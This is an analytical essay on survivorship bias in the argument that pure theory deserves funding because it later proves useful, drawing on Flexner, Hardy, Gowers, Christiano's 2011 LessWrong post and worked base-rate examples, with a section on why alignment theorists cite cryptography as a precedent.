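# Survivorship bias in arguments from the usefulness of pure theory

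## The argument from useful pure theory and the survivorship objection

Pure theory is theoretical research done without a practical use in view. Universities, governments and private foundations fund much of it, and its defenders often justify the expense by citing precedents, past cases of theory that later became useful. Abraham Flexner, the founding director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, built an essay on such cases as early as 1939. Two precedents often cited today are RSA encryption and zero-knowledge proofs, both from cryptography, the mathematics of protecting information.

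Older ciphers required both parties to share a secret key before they could exchange messages. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman removed that need in the 1970s by introducing public-key encryption, in which each person publishes one key that anyone can use to scramble a message and keeps private a second key that unscrambles it. RSA, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman introduced in 1977, was the first practical public-key system available to the public, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*. Its security relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but working out the primes from their product is very hard.

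A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing why it is true. For example, someone can show that they know a password without disclosing it. *How Unknowable Math Can Help Hide Secrets* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) traces the idea to computational complexity theory, the study of how difficult mathematical problems are.

Public-key cryptography is a stronger precedent than zero-knowledge proofs. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Cryptography and Computer Security* (2026) describes cryptography as essential to messaging, banking and everyday browsing, and public-key methods are a large part of the reason. The same review lists fewer uses for zero-knowledge proofs: a cryptocurrency, Zcash, whose users can prove that they can afford a payment without showing their balance; a scheme for showing that a photograph came from a verified camera and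 underwent only permitted edits; and experimental systems for tracking nuclear warheads. These are real uses of what began as theory, but it would be a stretch to call most of them indispensable.

### The argument in steps

Stripped down, the argument for funding pure theory has three steps:

1. Some theory that had no apparent use when people worked on it later became indispensable.
2. Nobody could have said in advance which theory that would be.
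3. So theory with no present use deserves funding.

The two premises above are not enough to support the conclusion. Suppose a funder cannot tell which theory is promising and so picks programmes more or less blindly. Let *p* be the share of programmes that turn out useful, *V* the average benefit from one that does, and *C* the cost of a programme. Blind funding is worthwhile when *p* × *V* is greater than *C*. RSA gives a funder some idea of how large *V* can get but almost no idea of *p*.

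The unpredictability in the second step also weakens the advocate's case more than it first seems to. If nobody can predict which programmes will succeed, the funder must also pay for those that fail, and the successes must be worth enough to cover the total cost. If one programme in 200 succeeds and each costs £1 million, the average success must be worth £200 million for the funder to break even. Successes in pure theory may well be worth that much, but the argument depends on this, and naming one success, however spectacular, does not establish it.

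### Survivorship bias

Critics of the argument say that its examples suffer from survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that succeeded or lasted because the others are out of sight. The standard illustration is mutual funds, which pool many savers' money. Fund companies tend to close their worst funds or merge them into better ones, and the closed funds then drop out of the performance records. If 100 funds start the year, and 80 gain 6% while the other 20 lose 10% and close, a saver who checks the records afterwards will find an average gain of 6%, although the average across all 100 was 2.8%. Real gaps are usually smaller, but they recur every year. A 1996 study by the economists Elton, Gruber and Blake estimated the bias across the US mutual fund industry at 0.9% a year.

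Failed theories do not disappear from the record as completely as closed funds do, because the papers stay in the library. But few people write popular histories of a formalism that nobody ended up using, and nobody cites one in a grant proposal as a reason to fund the next. An advocate could therefore list the same ten successes whether ten programmes out of twenty had proved useful or ten out of ten thousand.

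Two examples of useful pure theory are very weak evidence of how often pure theory becomes useful. If 1,000 independent theoretical programmes each had only a 1 in 200 chance of becoming useful, the probability that at least two would succeed would still be about 96%. An advocate would almost certainly have two good examples to cite whether the success rate were 1 in 200 or one half. The examples do refute the claim that pure theory is never useful, but a funder needs support for a much stronger claim.

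The survivorship objection removes one piece of evidence for funding theory but supplies none against it, just as learning about closed funds does not show that investing loses money. To get further, both sides need the missing denominator, and three terms help in looking for it.

The **base rate** is the share of all comparable programmes, failures included, that paid off. It is the *p* of the formula above.

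The **reference class** is the group of past cases that someone treats as comparable to the one being judged. The base rate depends on which cases are included, and no rule settles that choice. A commenter on *Why theorems*, an online defence of mathematical proof in AI safety, came up with a discouraging class, in which central banking is centuries older than macroeconomic theory and gambling is millennia older than probability theory. The commenter then found an exception, since the logic of Gödel, Church and Turing was available decades before anyone built the processors it describes, and ended up unconvinced by the class. Someone who counts only mathematical logic and computing will get a base rate more favourable to pure theory than someone who counts all of human practice.

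The **counterfactual payoff** is the part of a benefit that would not have come, or would have come later, without the earlier theory. Suppose a theory leads to a technique worth £50 million a year, which engineers would have found four years later anyway. The counterfactual payoff is then £200 million, however many decades the technique stays in use. The commenter on *Why theorems* also raised a historical case. Archimedes' theory of pressure was available to the engineers who built the Roman aqueducts, but it is unclear whether it made a difference to them. An advocate who ignores the counterfactual overstates *V*, in addition to any overstatement of *p* from survivorship bias.

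### Why alignment theorists cite cryptography

The argument now also appears in discussions of how to make artificial intelligence safe. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems reliably do what their developers or users intend, and alignment theory is the mathematical or conceptual part of that effort. Some theorists study "debate", a proposed training method in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a weaker judge. They ask under what conditions honesty is the winning strategy, and when no rules could make it so. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit in California, has described a more informal method, in which its researchers reject a training algorithm as soon as they can tell a plausible story about how it eventually breaks down. This lets them discard most ideas on paper, though ARC acknowledges that they may miss approaches that would work on real models.

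Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who spent two years on leave at OpenAI, told the UK's AI Security Institute in an October 2025 talk that progress in AI alignment had been almost entirely empirical. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, he described the fear that methods supported only by experiments will stop working when it counts, on a system far more capable than any researchers could test. He also admitted that after several years he had no systematic answer to what theorists could do about this.

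Cryptography seems to have already solved a similar problem. Cryptographers have to assume an opponent who will search for any weakness and may try attacks nobody has tried before, so a record of failed attacks is not enough. On the page for UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, a fund of over £27 million for alignment research, two of its expert advisers make the link to AI. Shafi Goldwasser, one of the inventors of zero-knowledge proofs, calls provable guarantees "absolutely fundamental" for AI because it is an attractive target for adversaries. Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist at Boston University, says such guarantees suit any problem whose solution has to hold up under optimisation pressure, meaning a hard search for ways around it. In the abstract for MIT CSAIL's *CSAIL Forum with Shafi Goldwasser* (2025), Goldwasser writes more directly that cryptographic tools have for decades made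 platforms trustworthy even though worst-case adversaries control them. She is an expert on this history, but she is also describing the success of her own field.

A second version of the comparison concerns how a vague worry becomes mathematics. In *My research methodology* (2021), Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, answered readers who doubted that anyone could do theory about something as loosely defined as a misaligned AI. He said that early cryptographers worked in much the same way. Their method amounted to "Tell a story about how someone learns something about your secret", and precise definitions of security came only gradually. Work on zero-knowledge proofs likewise began with intuitive notions of "cheating" and "learning". Christiano conceded that the likeness is imperfect, because most of theoretical computer science leaves the vague stage quickly. A theorist can also specify a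 mathematical object completely, which nobody can do for a story about the world. He tentatively guessed that there was a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were on the way and that empirical work was all that mattered.

Other alignment researchers and funders draw their precedents from more distant fields. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a page of research problems the institute would like to fund, compares the hoped-for concepts to entropy, the measure of uncertainty that made information theory tractable. *How theory can help AI safety*, an essay on agent foundations (the branch of alignment theory that tries to define an agent mathematically), cites Einstein's equation relating mass and energy, Turing's proof that one machine can run any computation, and Shannon's theory of communication. Each of these gave engineers a reason to pursue or drop a whole category of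 work, and the essay concludes that agent foundations "can do the same". The survivorship objection applies fully here, because every historical theory in the essay is a success, so a reader can't tell how many theories were meant to redirect engineers and did not.

The objection applies less to Goldwasser and Christiano, because they mostly don't make the three-step argument. They claim that a particular method suits a particular problem, and one good example can support such a claim if it resembles the problem closely enough. That resemblance is open to doubt, even among people who teach the comparison. The lecturers of MIT's *Cryptography and Machine Learning* (2026) present cryptography as a "playbook" for building trust in machine learning. Yet on slides for the same course, MIT lecturers put "Theory to Practice" under cryptography and "Empirically Driven" under AI, and told students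 to expect different models, goals and adversaries.

Alignment theory also differs from pure theory in purpose. Alignment theorists have a practical problem in view from the start, so by the definition above their work is use-inspired rather than pure. It seeks basic understanding because a practical problem requires it. If the famous precedents were pure theory, they are precedents for a different kind of work. If they were use-inspired, they fit alignment better but no longer support the claim that theory with no use in view deserves funding.

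### Three positions and what divides them

Flexner's followers argue that theory becomes useful in ways nobody can plan, so a funder who demands a use in advance will get less use in the end. Their opponents argue that the examples are selected, so a list of successes is no guide to what the next programme will produce. Others accept that the examples are selected but fund theory anyway, because they believe rare large successes make up for the failures, much as a venture capitalist expects most investments to lose money.

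The last position is compatible with a very low success rate. If one programme in 1,000 succeeds and its benefits are worth 5,000 times what a programme costs, the whole portfolio returns five times its cost. But if only a tenth of that benefit is counterfactual, because the rest would have arrived soon enough by some other route, the portfolio returns half its cost. So anyone who defends theory in this way has to know the average return on research, including the failures, and not just the size of the best case.

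Flexner's position depends more on history, particularly on whether RSA and zero-knowledge proofs were pure theory. They may not have been. Yael Kalai, a cryptographer at MIT, has told MIT CSAIL that her approach responds to "what the world throws at us". Theorists who work like that are not good examples of the indifference to use that Flexner praised.

The sceptics mainly want to know how often research finds a use. They are right that nobody can work out this rate from a list of successes, but they do not know it either, and their objection would be far less damaging if the rate were one in five than if it were one in a thousand.

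After settling these questions, a funder of alignment theory must still decide which past cases the theory resembles. The time available may matter as much as the subject matter. Flexner's kind of theory can take decades to become useful, and Petillo's *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy* describes a disagreement between alignment theorists over whether there is enough time. Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of agents and hopes for safety conjectures as well supported as those of cryptography, expected dangerous AI to be several decades off and thought theory was the best use of the time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had backed such work for years, but by then it had turned to outreach and policy because its leaders believed too little time remained to develop the theory.

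## The case that useless knowledge turns out useful

In *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge*, Flexner (1939) recalled asking George Eastman, the founder of Kodak, who was the world's most useful worker in science. Eastman, who meant to leave his fortune to education in useful subjects, named the radio pioneer Guglielmo Marconi. Flexner replied that Marconi's share in radio was "practically negligible".

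Flexner told Eastman that "Marconi was inevitable" because of earlier work in physics. James Clerk Maxwell did the calculations on electricity and magnetism in 1865 and published a full treatise in 1873. Heinrich Hertz detected the waves that carry radio signals in 1887 and 1888. According to Flexner, neither man had any practical objective, and their work left Marconi only the last technical detail, mainly a receiver that engineers had almost entirely abandoned by 1939.

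This counterfactual argument is reasonable. If somebody else would soon have built a radio, Marconi's contribution was only the time he saved. But Flexner never asks whether others would also have made Maxwell's and Hertz's discoveries. The British physicist Oliver Lodge was producing similar waves along wires in 1888, so someone else would probably have made Hertz's discovery soon. Later in the essay, Flexner compares science to the Mississippi, fed by many streams, and warns against crediting a discovery wholly to one person. By that standard Marconi deserves some credit too. Rauch, reviewing a 2017 reissue of the essay, thought Flexner "a little too hard" on Marconi.

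The other examples vary in quality. Michael Faraday's work on electricity, Gauss's non-Euclidean geometry and the algebra of groups fit the thesis, since curiosity motivated them and physicists or engineers later needed them. Probability theory fits less well, because its inventors wanted to understand gambling. By Flexner's account, it did not achieve that purpose but later proved useful for insurance. His example from industry involves no theory, only workmen at a French rayon factory who found that the thread spun better when the water supply failed.

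From cases like these he concluded that most of the great discoveries that ended up benefiting mankind came from people driven by curiosity. Even if he was right, a funder might do better to back research with a practical aim. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 research programmes are driven by curiosity and 50 by a practical aim, and that the first group makes nine great discoveries and the second makes one. Curiosity-driven programmes then account for 90% of the discoveries, but each had slightly less than a 1% chance of making one, compared with 2% for each practical programme.

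### What Flexner conceded

Flexner knew that a lot of research comes to nothing. He wrote that he was "not for a moment suggesting" that everything done in laboratories would find a use, and that his policy would free "some harmless cranks" and "waste some precious dollars". He also denied that use is what justifies research. In his view a mathematical truth justifies itself, as a poem or a symphony does, and so do the institutions that make room for it. He hoped that useless knowledge would go on having useful consequences, but said he did not defend his Institute on that ground.

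He is not entirely consistent about this. After admitting the waste, he says that it only looks prodigious, because all the waste in developing bacteriology is nothing compared with the benefits that came from Pasteur, Koch, Ehrlich and others. He is right to count failures along with successes, but he does so for a single field that he picked because it had succeeded, and he leaves out fields that came to nothing as a whole. He adds that these benefits could never have come if the idea of use had entered the scientists' minds. Yet soon afterwards he describes Pasteur working on the problems of brewers and Ehrlich going "fiercely" after a treatment for syphilis.

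People who invoke the essay often claim more than Flexner did. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Robbert Dijkgraaf on The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge*, which promotes the reissue, says it does not make sense to concentrate on the most identifiable and urgent problems, and cites Flexner in support. But Flexner had no quarrel with engineering schools, and he granted that practical difficulties sometimes prompt good theory. In DW's 2017 interview *What is the usefulness of useless knowledge?*, Robbert Dijkgraaf, the mathematical physicist who then directed the Institute, said that the immense breakthroughs "always" came as by-products of fundamental enquiry, whereas Flexner had said "most" did.

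### Hardy's forecast

The Cambridge number theorist G. H. Hardy agreed with Flexner that mathematics needs no practical justification, but was far more doubtful that it would prove useful. In 1940 he wrote that the great bulk of higher mathematics was useless and that nothing he had discovered was ever likely to affect anybody's comfort. This consoled him somewhat, since number theory and relativity had no military use and he expected none for many years.

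RSA, which came 37 years later, made these remarks famous. It uses theorems about prime numbers by Fermat and Euler, two of the mathematicians whose work Hardy had called almost wholly useless. It can protect military secrets as easily as bank transfers. Timothy Gowers, in *The Importance of Mathematics*, a lecture he gave in Paris in 2000, mentions RSA as an application of number theory that Hardy "certainly did not expect", and adds that people had already pointed this out many times.

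Hardy was less wrong than the story suggests. He counted knowledge as useful only if it was likely to add to human comfort now or fairly soon, and by that test his forecast held for a generation. He also acknowledged that this might change with time, and recalled that nobody had foreseen how physicists would use matrices and groups.

Hardy's remarks are better evidence for Flexner's side than most of the success stories are, because he chose his examples before the outcome was known, as in a tiny forward study. He listed modern geometry and algebra, number theory, set theory, the theory of functions, relativity and quantum mechanics as subjects that failed the test of usefulness. Since then, engineers have used quantum mechanics to develop the transistor and the laser, relativity to correct the clocks in satellite navigation, and modern algebra to design the codes that repair errors in phones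 and discs. Set theory has found no practical use on that scale. Flexner, writing a year before Hardy, had reached the opposite verdict on relativity, crediting it with "infinite practical bearings".

This is a good success rate for useless knowledge, but it is measured over whole fields. One application is enough to make all of number theory count as useful, although most of its theorems still have no use outside mathematics. Funders pay for programmes and people, and their success rate could be far lower.

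### Rowlett's collection and Dijkgraaf's essay

By 2011 research councils in Britain and the United States were pressing applicants to predict the impact of their work. In *The unplanned impact of mathematics*, a collection for *Nature*, Peter Rowlett objected that nobody can guarantee in advance which pure mathematics will find an application. He argued that unless mathematicians follow their ideas far beyond any apparent relevance, the right piece of mathematics will not be available when somebody needs it. He asked members of the British Society for the History of Mathematics for little-known examples, leaving out the number theory used in cryptography because it was too familiar.

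The best of the seven stories is about modems. In the 1960s the engineer Gordon Lang wanted to send data over noisy telephone lines. He described each possible signal by a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space of several dimensions. Noise shifts the point slightly, so every signal needs a small sphere of empty space around it, and the more tightly the spheres pack, the more signals fit. Geometers had already studied a very dense packing in eight dimensions, known as E8, and in the 1970s Lang built a modem that used it. Donald Coxeter, who had helped him with the mathematics, was appalled to see his beautiful theories put to practical use.

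Lang had an engineering problem, searched existing mathematics and found his answer there, exactly as Rowlett says. But he needed the packing, not a proof that it was the best one. Maryna Viazovska supplied that proof only in 2016. The same story is used to defend Thomas Hales's 1998 proof that greengrocers stack oranges in the most efficient way, which one greengrocer had called a waste of taxpayers' money. That proof also came some twenty years after the modem. The usefulness of one part of a theory doesn't make every later theorem about the same objects useful.

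Several of the other stories are about theory developed with a use in view. Joseph Fourier developed his series to study how heat flows. Probability took shape after a gambler who was losing money asked Blaise Pascal for an explanation. Bernhard Riemann foresaw that his curved spaces might describe the physical world, though he could not have foreseen general relativity.

Quaternions are a stronger example for the defence. William Rowan Hamilton devised this four-part number system in 1843 and promoted it for the rest of his life as a tool for mechanics and optics. Physicists preferred vector calculus, and for most of the twentieth century mathematicians regarded quaternions as beautiful but minor. Then programmers found that they handle rotations in three dimensions very well, and robotics and computer games now depend on them. Anyone counting failures in 1950 would have included quaternions.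 Any such count includes some theories that will prove useful later, so it understates how many eventually will. This matters little to a funder who needs results within twenty years.

Dijkgraaf's companion essay to the 2017 reissue of Flexner uses the Institute itself as its main example. The 1939 New York World's Fair presented a future that included an automatic dishwasher and a robot that smoked, but neither nuclear energy nor the electronic computer. Nuclear energy and the computer both had roots in the Institute, which Flexner had designed to keep scholars away from practical matters. John von Neumann, whose early reputation came from pure mathematics and quantum theory, had a computer built there based on Alan Turing's abstract universal machine. By Dijkgraaf's own account, however, von Neumann gathered his engineers because the nuclear bomb programme needed large-scale calculations,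 so the machine was built for a practical purpose even though the idea came from logic. Nuclear arms, the other example, are also not obviously a benefit.

Dijkgraaf borrows the phrase "not-yet-applied" research from the chemist George Porter. The phrase implies that every unused theory will eventually be used, but his recommendation is milder: a balanced portfolio of safe short-term projects and risky long-term ones. In Scientific American he describes the path from basic research to use as "complex and cyclic", with new technology feeding back into theory. Few sceptics would reject a balanced portfolio. They disagree with him about how much of it should be pure theory, and he gives no proportion.

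Some benefits of pure research do not depend on anyone finding a use for the theory. The Institute for Advanced Study's online extract from the reissue of *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge* points out that research also trains able people and produces tools such as the World Wide Web, which began as a way for particle physicists to collaborate. Survivorship bias matters less for these benefits, because a failed programme trains its students too. But students also learn by working on practical problems, and the Web was built to solve a practical problem.

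Der Standard (2017) reports his most striking figure, that an estimated 30% of US economic output comes from inventions that quantum physics made possible. The figure covers one very successful theory and doesn't account for what engineers would have built without that theory, so it is a poor substitute for measured returns on research as a whole.

### What a list of successes can support

The three steps of the argument for funding pure theory need very different amounts of evidence. One good example, such as Maxwell's equations, is enough to prove that theory has sometimes become useful.

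A list shows that some uses took people by surprise, but it does much less to show that uses are unpredictable. Rowlett had asked for *unplanned* impact, so his contributors had no reason to send in theories whose use somebody had foreseen. In The Aperiodical's *the unplanned impact of mathematics* (2011), he invited readers to send more examples of the same kind. If 100 theories had found a use and experts had foreseen 90 of them, he could still have filled his pages with the other ten.

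To learn how well people predict which theories will prove useful, somebody would have to collect forecasts made in advance, as Hardy's was, and check whether the theories that experts rated promising found uses more often than the rest. Suppose experts had modest skill and could identify a tenth of all programmes, each three times as likely to succeed as any of the others. Three-quarters of the successes would still come from outside that tenth, so there would be many surprising successes in the history books, but a funder would do better by starting with the experts' choices.

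The conclusion that funding theory broadly is the best policy requires a comparison with other uses of the money, and a list of successes doesn't provide one. Someone could accept that theory has been useful and that its uses are hard to foresee, yet still prefer to fund use-inspired theory. Christiano, for example, has replied to such defences that physicists would have worked out non-Euclidean geometry once they needed it.

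Bedessem and Ruphy (2016), in *Serendipity*, go further and argue that practical research produces more surprises than free research. Pure scientists isolate a phenomenon in the laboratory and interpret it within one broad theory, which leaves little room for anything unexpected. Applied scientists intervene in messy systems they only partly understand. For example, doctors gave cancer patients a drug that blocks the growth of blood vessels and discovered that it can stimulate tumours. The argument is plausible for experimental science, but it too relies on a few chosen cases, and it is hard to apply to mathematics, which has no laboratory. Bedessem and Ruphy also set aside unforeseen applications, which are what Flexner and Rowlett care about.

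### Gowers and the finance minister

Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, admits that most mathematicians do not work on practical problems, even in fields that sound practical. Theoretical computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem. He notes that an algorithm could be a historic breakthrough by that standard and still need about 10<sup>18</sup> steps to handle a network of 100 points. He still thinks that mathematics as a whole has repaid its small cost many times over, though he gives no figures.

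Gowers then imagines a finance minister who wants to pay only for teaching and the practical branches. He first gives the familiar reply that unexpected uses turn up, with RSA and knot theory as examples. The minister can reasonably answer that he doesn't have to predict which research will prove useful, only cut large areas with, say, a one in ten thousand chance of producing any economic benefit in the next fifty years. Gowers responds that mathematics is too interconnected for such a cut to be safe. People working on a hard practical problem use tools from all over the subject and don't know beforehand which they will need, so cutting the less useful parts would damage the more useful ones.

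Gowers's illustration starts with prime numbers. The primes 5, 11, 17, 23 and 29 are evenly spaced, and mathematicians wanted to know whether such runs of primes can be any length. They approached the question by studying evenly spaced runs in general sets of numbers. While finding a new proof of the main theorem about these runs, Gowers had to strengthen an older result about sums. Jean Bourgain adapted that argument to the Kakeya problem. One version of the problem asks how many thin pieces a pyramid must be cut into before sliding them together can shrink its volume by a given amount. Work on Kakeya in turn bears on the equations that describe waves, heat and fluids, which links the question about primes to physics.

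Gowers acknowledges its weak points. Nets Katz and Terence Tao soon improved on Bourgain's result without using Gowers's work, and Gowers says the connection becomes "somewhat tenuous" after two or three links.

Number theory may also fail to help physics through a chain of this kind, because the part of the Kakeya problem that number theorists helped with may not be the part that physicists need. Gowers also compares mathematics to an encyclopaedia, which he says would be much poorer if every entry nobody looks up were removed. But old theorems remain available when the grants stop, and the dispute with the minister is over which new research to fund.

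Gowers depends less on chosen examples than the other defenders do. The primes-to-physics chain is a chosen example, but he uses it to illustrate a claim about how the whole of mathematics fits together. That claim can be tested against theorems nobody has used, which a list of successes leaves out. It is wrong if most of those theorems have no route to anything practical.

Help spreads from one area of mathematics to distant ones if the number of links from each area, multiplied by the chance that help passes along each link, is comfortably above one. It dies out if the product is below one. Suppose each small area is linked to ten others, and an advance in one has a 1 in 5 chance of helping any given neighbour. There are 10,000 routes to areas four links away, each with a 1 in 625 chance of carrying the help that far, so on average it gets through along 16 of them. If the chance at each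 link is only 1 in 20, the average falls to about 0.06. Both figures are too high because the routes overlap, but the pattern is clear enough.

Researchers have begun to make maps of mathematics that could supply such numbers. *Connected Theorems* (2025) uses citations to estimate how much each field influences the others. The influence is nearly symmetrical overall, but fields that develop general theory tend to influence application-driven fields more than the reverse, as Gowers would expect. Analysis, for example, influences partial differential equations much more than they influence it. The fields also form clusters, however, which suggests that much of the help stays among closely linked fields. And a citation shows only that a mathematician drew on earlier work, not that the result could not have been proved without it.

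Mathlib, a library of mathematics that a computer has checked line by line, provides a stricter map. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (2026) describes the network of dependencies between its results, and every dependency is logically certified. Somebody could mark the theorems that engineers and scientists use, trace everything their proofs rely on, and measure how much of it is pure theory. The count would leave out ideas that inspired a proof without appearing in it, and it would reflect the tastes of the people who decide what goes into the library.

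Neither map is enough to decide what the minister should do, because a link between two fields does not show that paying for one is the cheapest way to advance the other. To test that, someone would have to study places where funding for a pure field collapsed while related applied fields kept theirs. If Gowers is right, the applied work should suffer after a delay, and the damage should be greater than the money saved could have repaired.

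## The case that the famous examples are selected

The fullest statement of the critics' case by someone who works on alignment is Paul Christiano's *The Value of Theoretical Research*, which he posted on the forum LessWrong in 2011, a decade before he founded ARC. He had planned a career in pure mathematics and later in theoretical computer science, and had once justified it by citing the use of number theory in cryptography. In the post, he listed seven of his old justifications and explained why he no longer believed them. The post is about how a clever, altruistic person should choose a career, but most of the reasoning applies just as well to a funder.

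### When mathematicians did the useful work

The first justification on his list is the three-step argument for funding pure theory, applied to mathematics. Christiano responded by asking when mathematicians had developed the parts that matter today. He named calculus, differential equations, statistics, linear algebra, numerical methods, group theory (the study of symmetry) and functional analysis (which treats whole functions as points in a space). He claimed that the important results in all of these came after an intelligent observer could have seen their uses. He found very little evidence that doing mathematics for its own sake works better than "waiting until new math is needed and then developing it".

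He thought number theory and cryptography were perhaps the best counterexample, but still too weak to give pure mathematics significant support. In a later comment he argued that public-key encryption did not depend on number theory, because cryptographers can also build it from lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), and early relatives of those systems appeared at about the same time as RSA.

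Christiano also rejected Flexner and Hardy's fallback argument that mathematics is worth having for its own sake. He asked who gets to enjoy it, since even intelligent outsiders cannot follow modern results. He added that someone who does value mathematics for itself might produce far more of it by increasing future capacity to do mathematics than by proving theorems now.

Christiano's standard of usefulness is much looser than Flexner's. For theoretical physics, he asked only whether the theory covers conditions that humans can engineer, which rules out most cosmology and high-energy physics for now. Maxwell's work on electricity and magnetism easily meets that standard, although Flexner's point was that Maxwell had no practical objective. So they disagree partly about what "useless" means. Both would have funded Maxwell, but they would have disagreed about number theory in 1940, which described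 nothing that anyone wanted to build.

### Hindsight

The commenter komponisto accused Christiano of hindsight bias. He argued that even Newton's most imaginative colleagues at Cambridge could not have predicted how important calculus would become, and that thinking about the orbits of planets was idle speculation in their day. He added that, by Christiano's reasoning, Newton should have spent his life inventing better farm tools.

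Christiano became more confident in this view after reading more history. Newton and Leibniz developed calculus to describe how things move. Mathematicians studied determinants, an early part of linear algebra, because they had systems of equations to solve. People sold insurance before there was a theory of probability, and collected large amounts of population data before there were statistical methods to analyse them.

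Christiano has the stronger argument on calculus. A policy of waiting requires only that some use be visible at the start, so it does not matter that nobody foresaw rockets. But the charge of hindsight bias is partly fair, because Christiano never specified what his "intelligent observer" is supposed to know, and a critic who already knows which theories proved useful can easily find early signs of use in them. Hardy was a highly intelligent observer, yet in 1940 he listed quantum mechanics among the useless subjects.

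Christiano conceded that group theory was by far the best counterexample, ahead of number theory. As komponisto pointed out, it began with the search for a formula to solve fifth-degree equations, when the formulas for the third and fourth degrees were already too complicated to be practical. Christiano admitted that he would certainly have argued against developing it, but he doubted that the world would have lost much.

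He was probably wrong about that. Another commenter, Douglas_Knight, answered that groups and number theory are used throughout computer science, for example in the codes that correct errors in data and in expanders, sparse networks that are nonetheless very hard to cut in two. Évariste Galois, whose work on the same equations did most to found group theory, also introduced the finite number systems used in the codes on compact discs. He published them in 1830, and the codes date from 1960. So mathematics of a kind that Christiano would have refused to fund ended up in most homes. It is harder to say whether the engineers of 1960 would have taken one year or thirty to invent these number systems themselves.

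### Curved space

JoshuaZ, then a doctoral student in number theory, suggested non-Euclidean geometry as a better precedent than cryptography. Nineteenth-century mathematicians worked out these geometries, in which the familiar rules about parallel lines fail, and Einstein later used curved space to explain gravity. Christiano replied that mathematicians could just as well have waited for Einstein. As he understood the history, Einstein suggested that space and time might be non-Euclidean before he learned that anyone had studied such geometries, so the need for them was clear without the earlier work.

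JoshuaZ doubted that Einstein could have worked out the mathematics alone, but allowed that others might have listened to his basic idea and supplied the rest. The historical evidence partly supports this. In 1912 Einstein turned to a mathematician friend, Marcel Grossmann, who led him to the existing work on curved spaces, and even with that help he did not finish the theory until 1915. Without it he would have taken longer, possibly by decades. The delay might still have made little practical difference, because engineers had hardly any use for general relativity until they launched navigation satellites in the 1970s.

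Douglas_Knight corrected Christiano's history in a way that supports Christiano's argument. Christiano had said that mathematicians developed non-Euclidean geometry without any connection to reality. Knight agreed only about the strand in which mathematicians changed the axioms to see what would follow. Gauss's work on curved surfaces grew out of his job as a surveyor, and Riemann described his geometry as an attempt to understand space. Einstein relied on their geometry, which had been about the real world from the beginning.

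### The sliver of number theory in RSA

JoshuaZ, a number theorist, had reason to like the story about RSA, but he did not find it compelling. He wrote that the number theory in RSA and Diffie-Hellman is not deep, and that one could explain both to a mathematician of the early 1800s, who would be puzzled mainly by the idea of very fast arithmetic. Cryptographers have since found uses for other parts of number theory, but he estimated that these are still a tiny fraction of the subject.

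Funders pay for new theorems, though, and as with sphere packing, the usefulness of old theorems is a poor guide to how useful new ones will be. Fermat and Euler proved the theorems behind RSA in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, but a grant in 1970 would have funded research at the edge of a subject that had been growing ever since. If the simplest results in a field are also the most likely to find a use, the success of the old ones makes the new ones look more promising than they are.

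### What waiting would cost

Another commenter, sark, asked for cases that would settle the matter, in which a practical use would have been impossible unless someone had already developed the theory as pure mathematics. He also asked what the pure mathematicians would have achieved if they had worked on practical problems instead. Nobody in the thread produced a clear case, but the discussion was short, and the participants were amateurs in history who did not search the archives.

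Whether to fund theory early or wait depends on which costs less. Suppose again that one programme in 200 succeeds, that each costs £1 million, and that a successful theory is worth £50 million a year once somebody applies it. Funding theory in advance then costs £200 million per success. A funder who waits pays only for the theory that people turn out to need, perhaps £5 million because it is a rush job, but loses £50 million for each year the application is delayed. Waiting is cheaper if the delay is shorter than (200 − 5) ÷ 50 = 3.9 years. If one programme in 20 succeeds, early funding costs £20 million per success, and waiting is cheaper only if the delay is shorter than (20 − 5) ÷ 50 = 0.3 years, or about four months.

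So Christiano's alternative depends on the base rate as heavily as the advocates' argument does. It also depends on how quickly mathematicians can produce a theory to order, and adamShimi, who joined the thread years later, gave a reason to think they often can't. Mathematics is incremental. Turing's theory of computation built on Gödel's logic, and both men used a style of argument that Cantor had invented to study infinite sets, a subject about as pure as mathematics gets. A funder who had waited would have had to pay for all these steps one after another, and extra money could have sped them up only to a limited extent.

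The general claim that pure theory can later prove useful is stronger than the example of Cantor's work leading to computers. Konrad Zuse completed a working programmable computer in Berlin in 1941, apparently without having read Turing, so engineers might have built computers at about the same time without Cantor's work.

Waiting also works only if people can tell when they are held up by a missing theory. The modem engineer Gordon Lang knew he needed a way to pack spheres tightly, and he found one. An engineer in his position with no geometry to consult might have concluded that telephone lines were too noisy.

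JeremyHahn defended pure mathematics while accepting much of Christiano's history. He wrote that applied scientists mostly invent the mathematics they need, and that pure mathematicians later rewrite the scattered ideas in a common language so that the next generation can learn them faster. If he is right, pure mathematics has a benefit that never appears on a list of surprising applications. That benefit would not be a reason to develop a theory before a use for it appears, though, because the rewriting happens afterwards.

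### How much three examples are worth

A funder can calculate how much weight to give a few successes, and the answer depends almost entirely on how the funder learned of them.

Suppose again that there are 1,000 independent programmes, and that the funder is unsure whether each had a 0.5% or a 5% chance of paying off. An advocate searches all 1,000 and names three that succeeded. If the rate is 0.5%, the chances of exactly zero, one and two successes are 0.7% (0.995<sup>1000</sup>), 3.3% and 8.4%, so the advocate has an 87.6% chance of finding at least three. If the rate is 5%, there will be about 50 successes, and the advocate is practically certain to find three. The list is therefore about 1.14 times (1 ÷ 0.876) as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one. A funder who began by thinking the two rates equally probable should now put the chance of the higher one at 53%.

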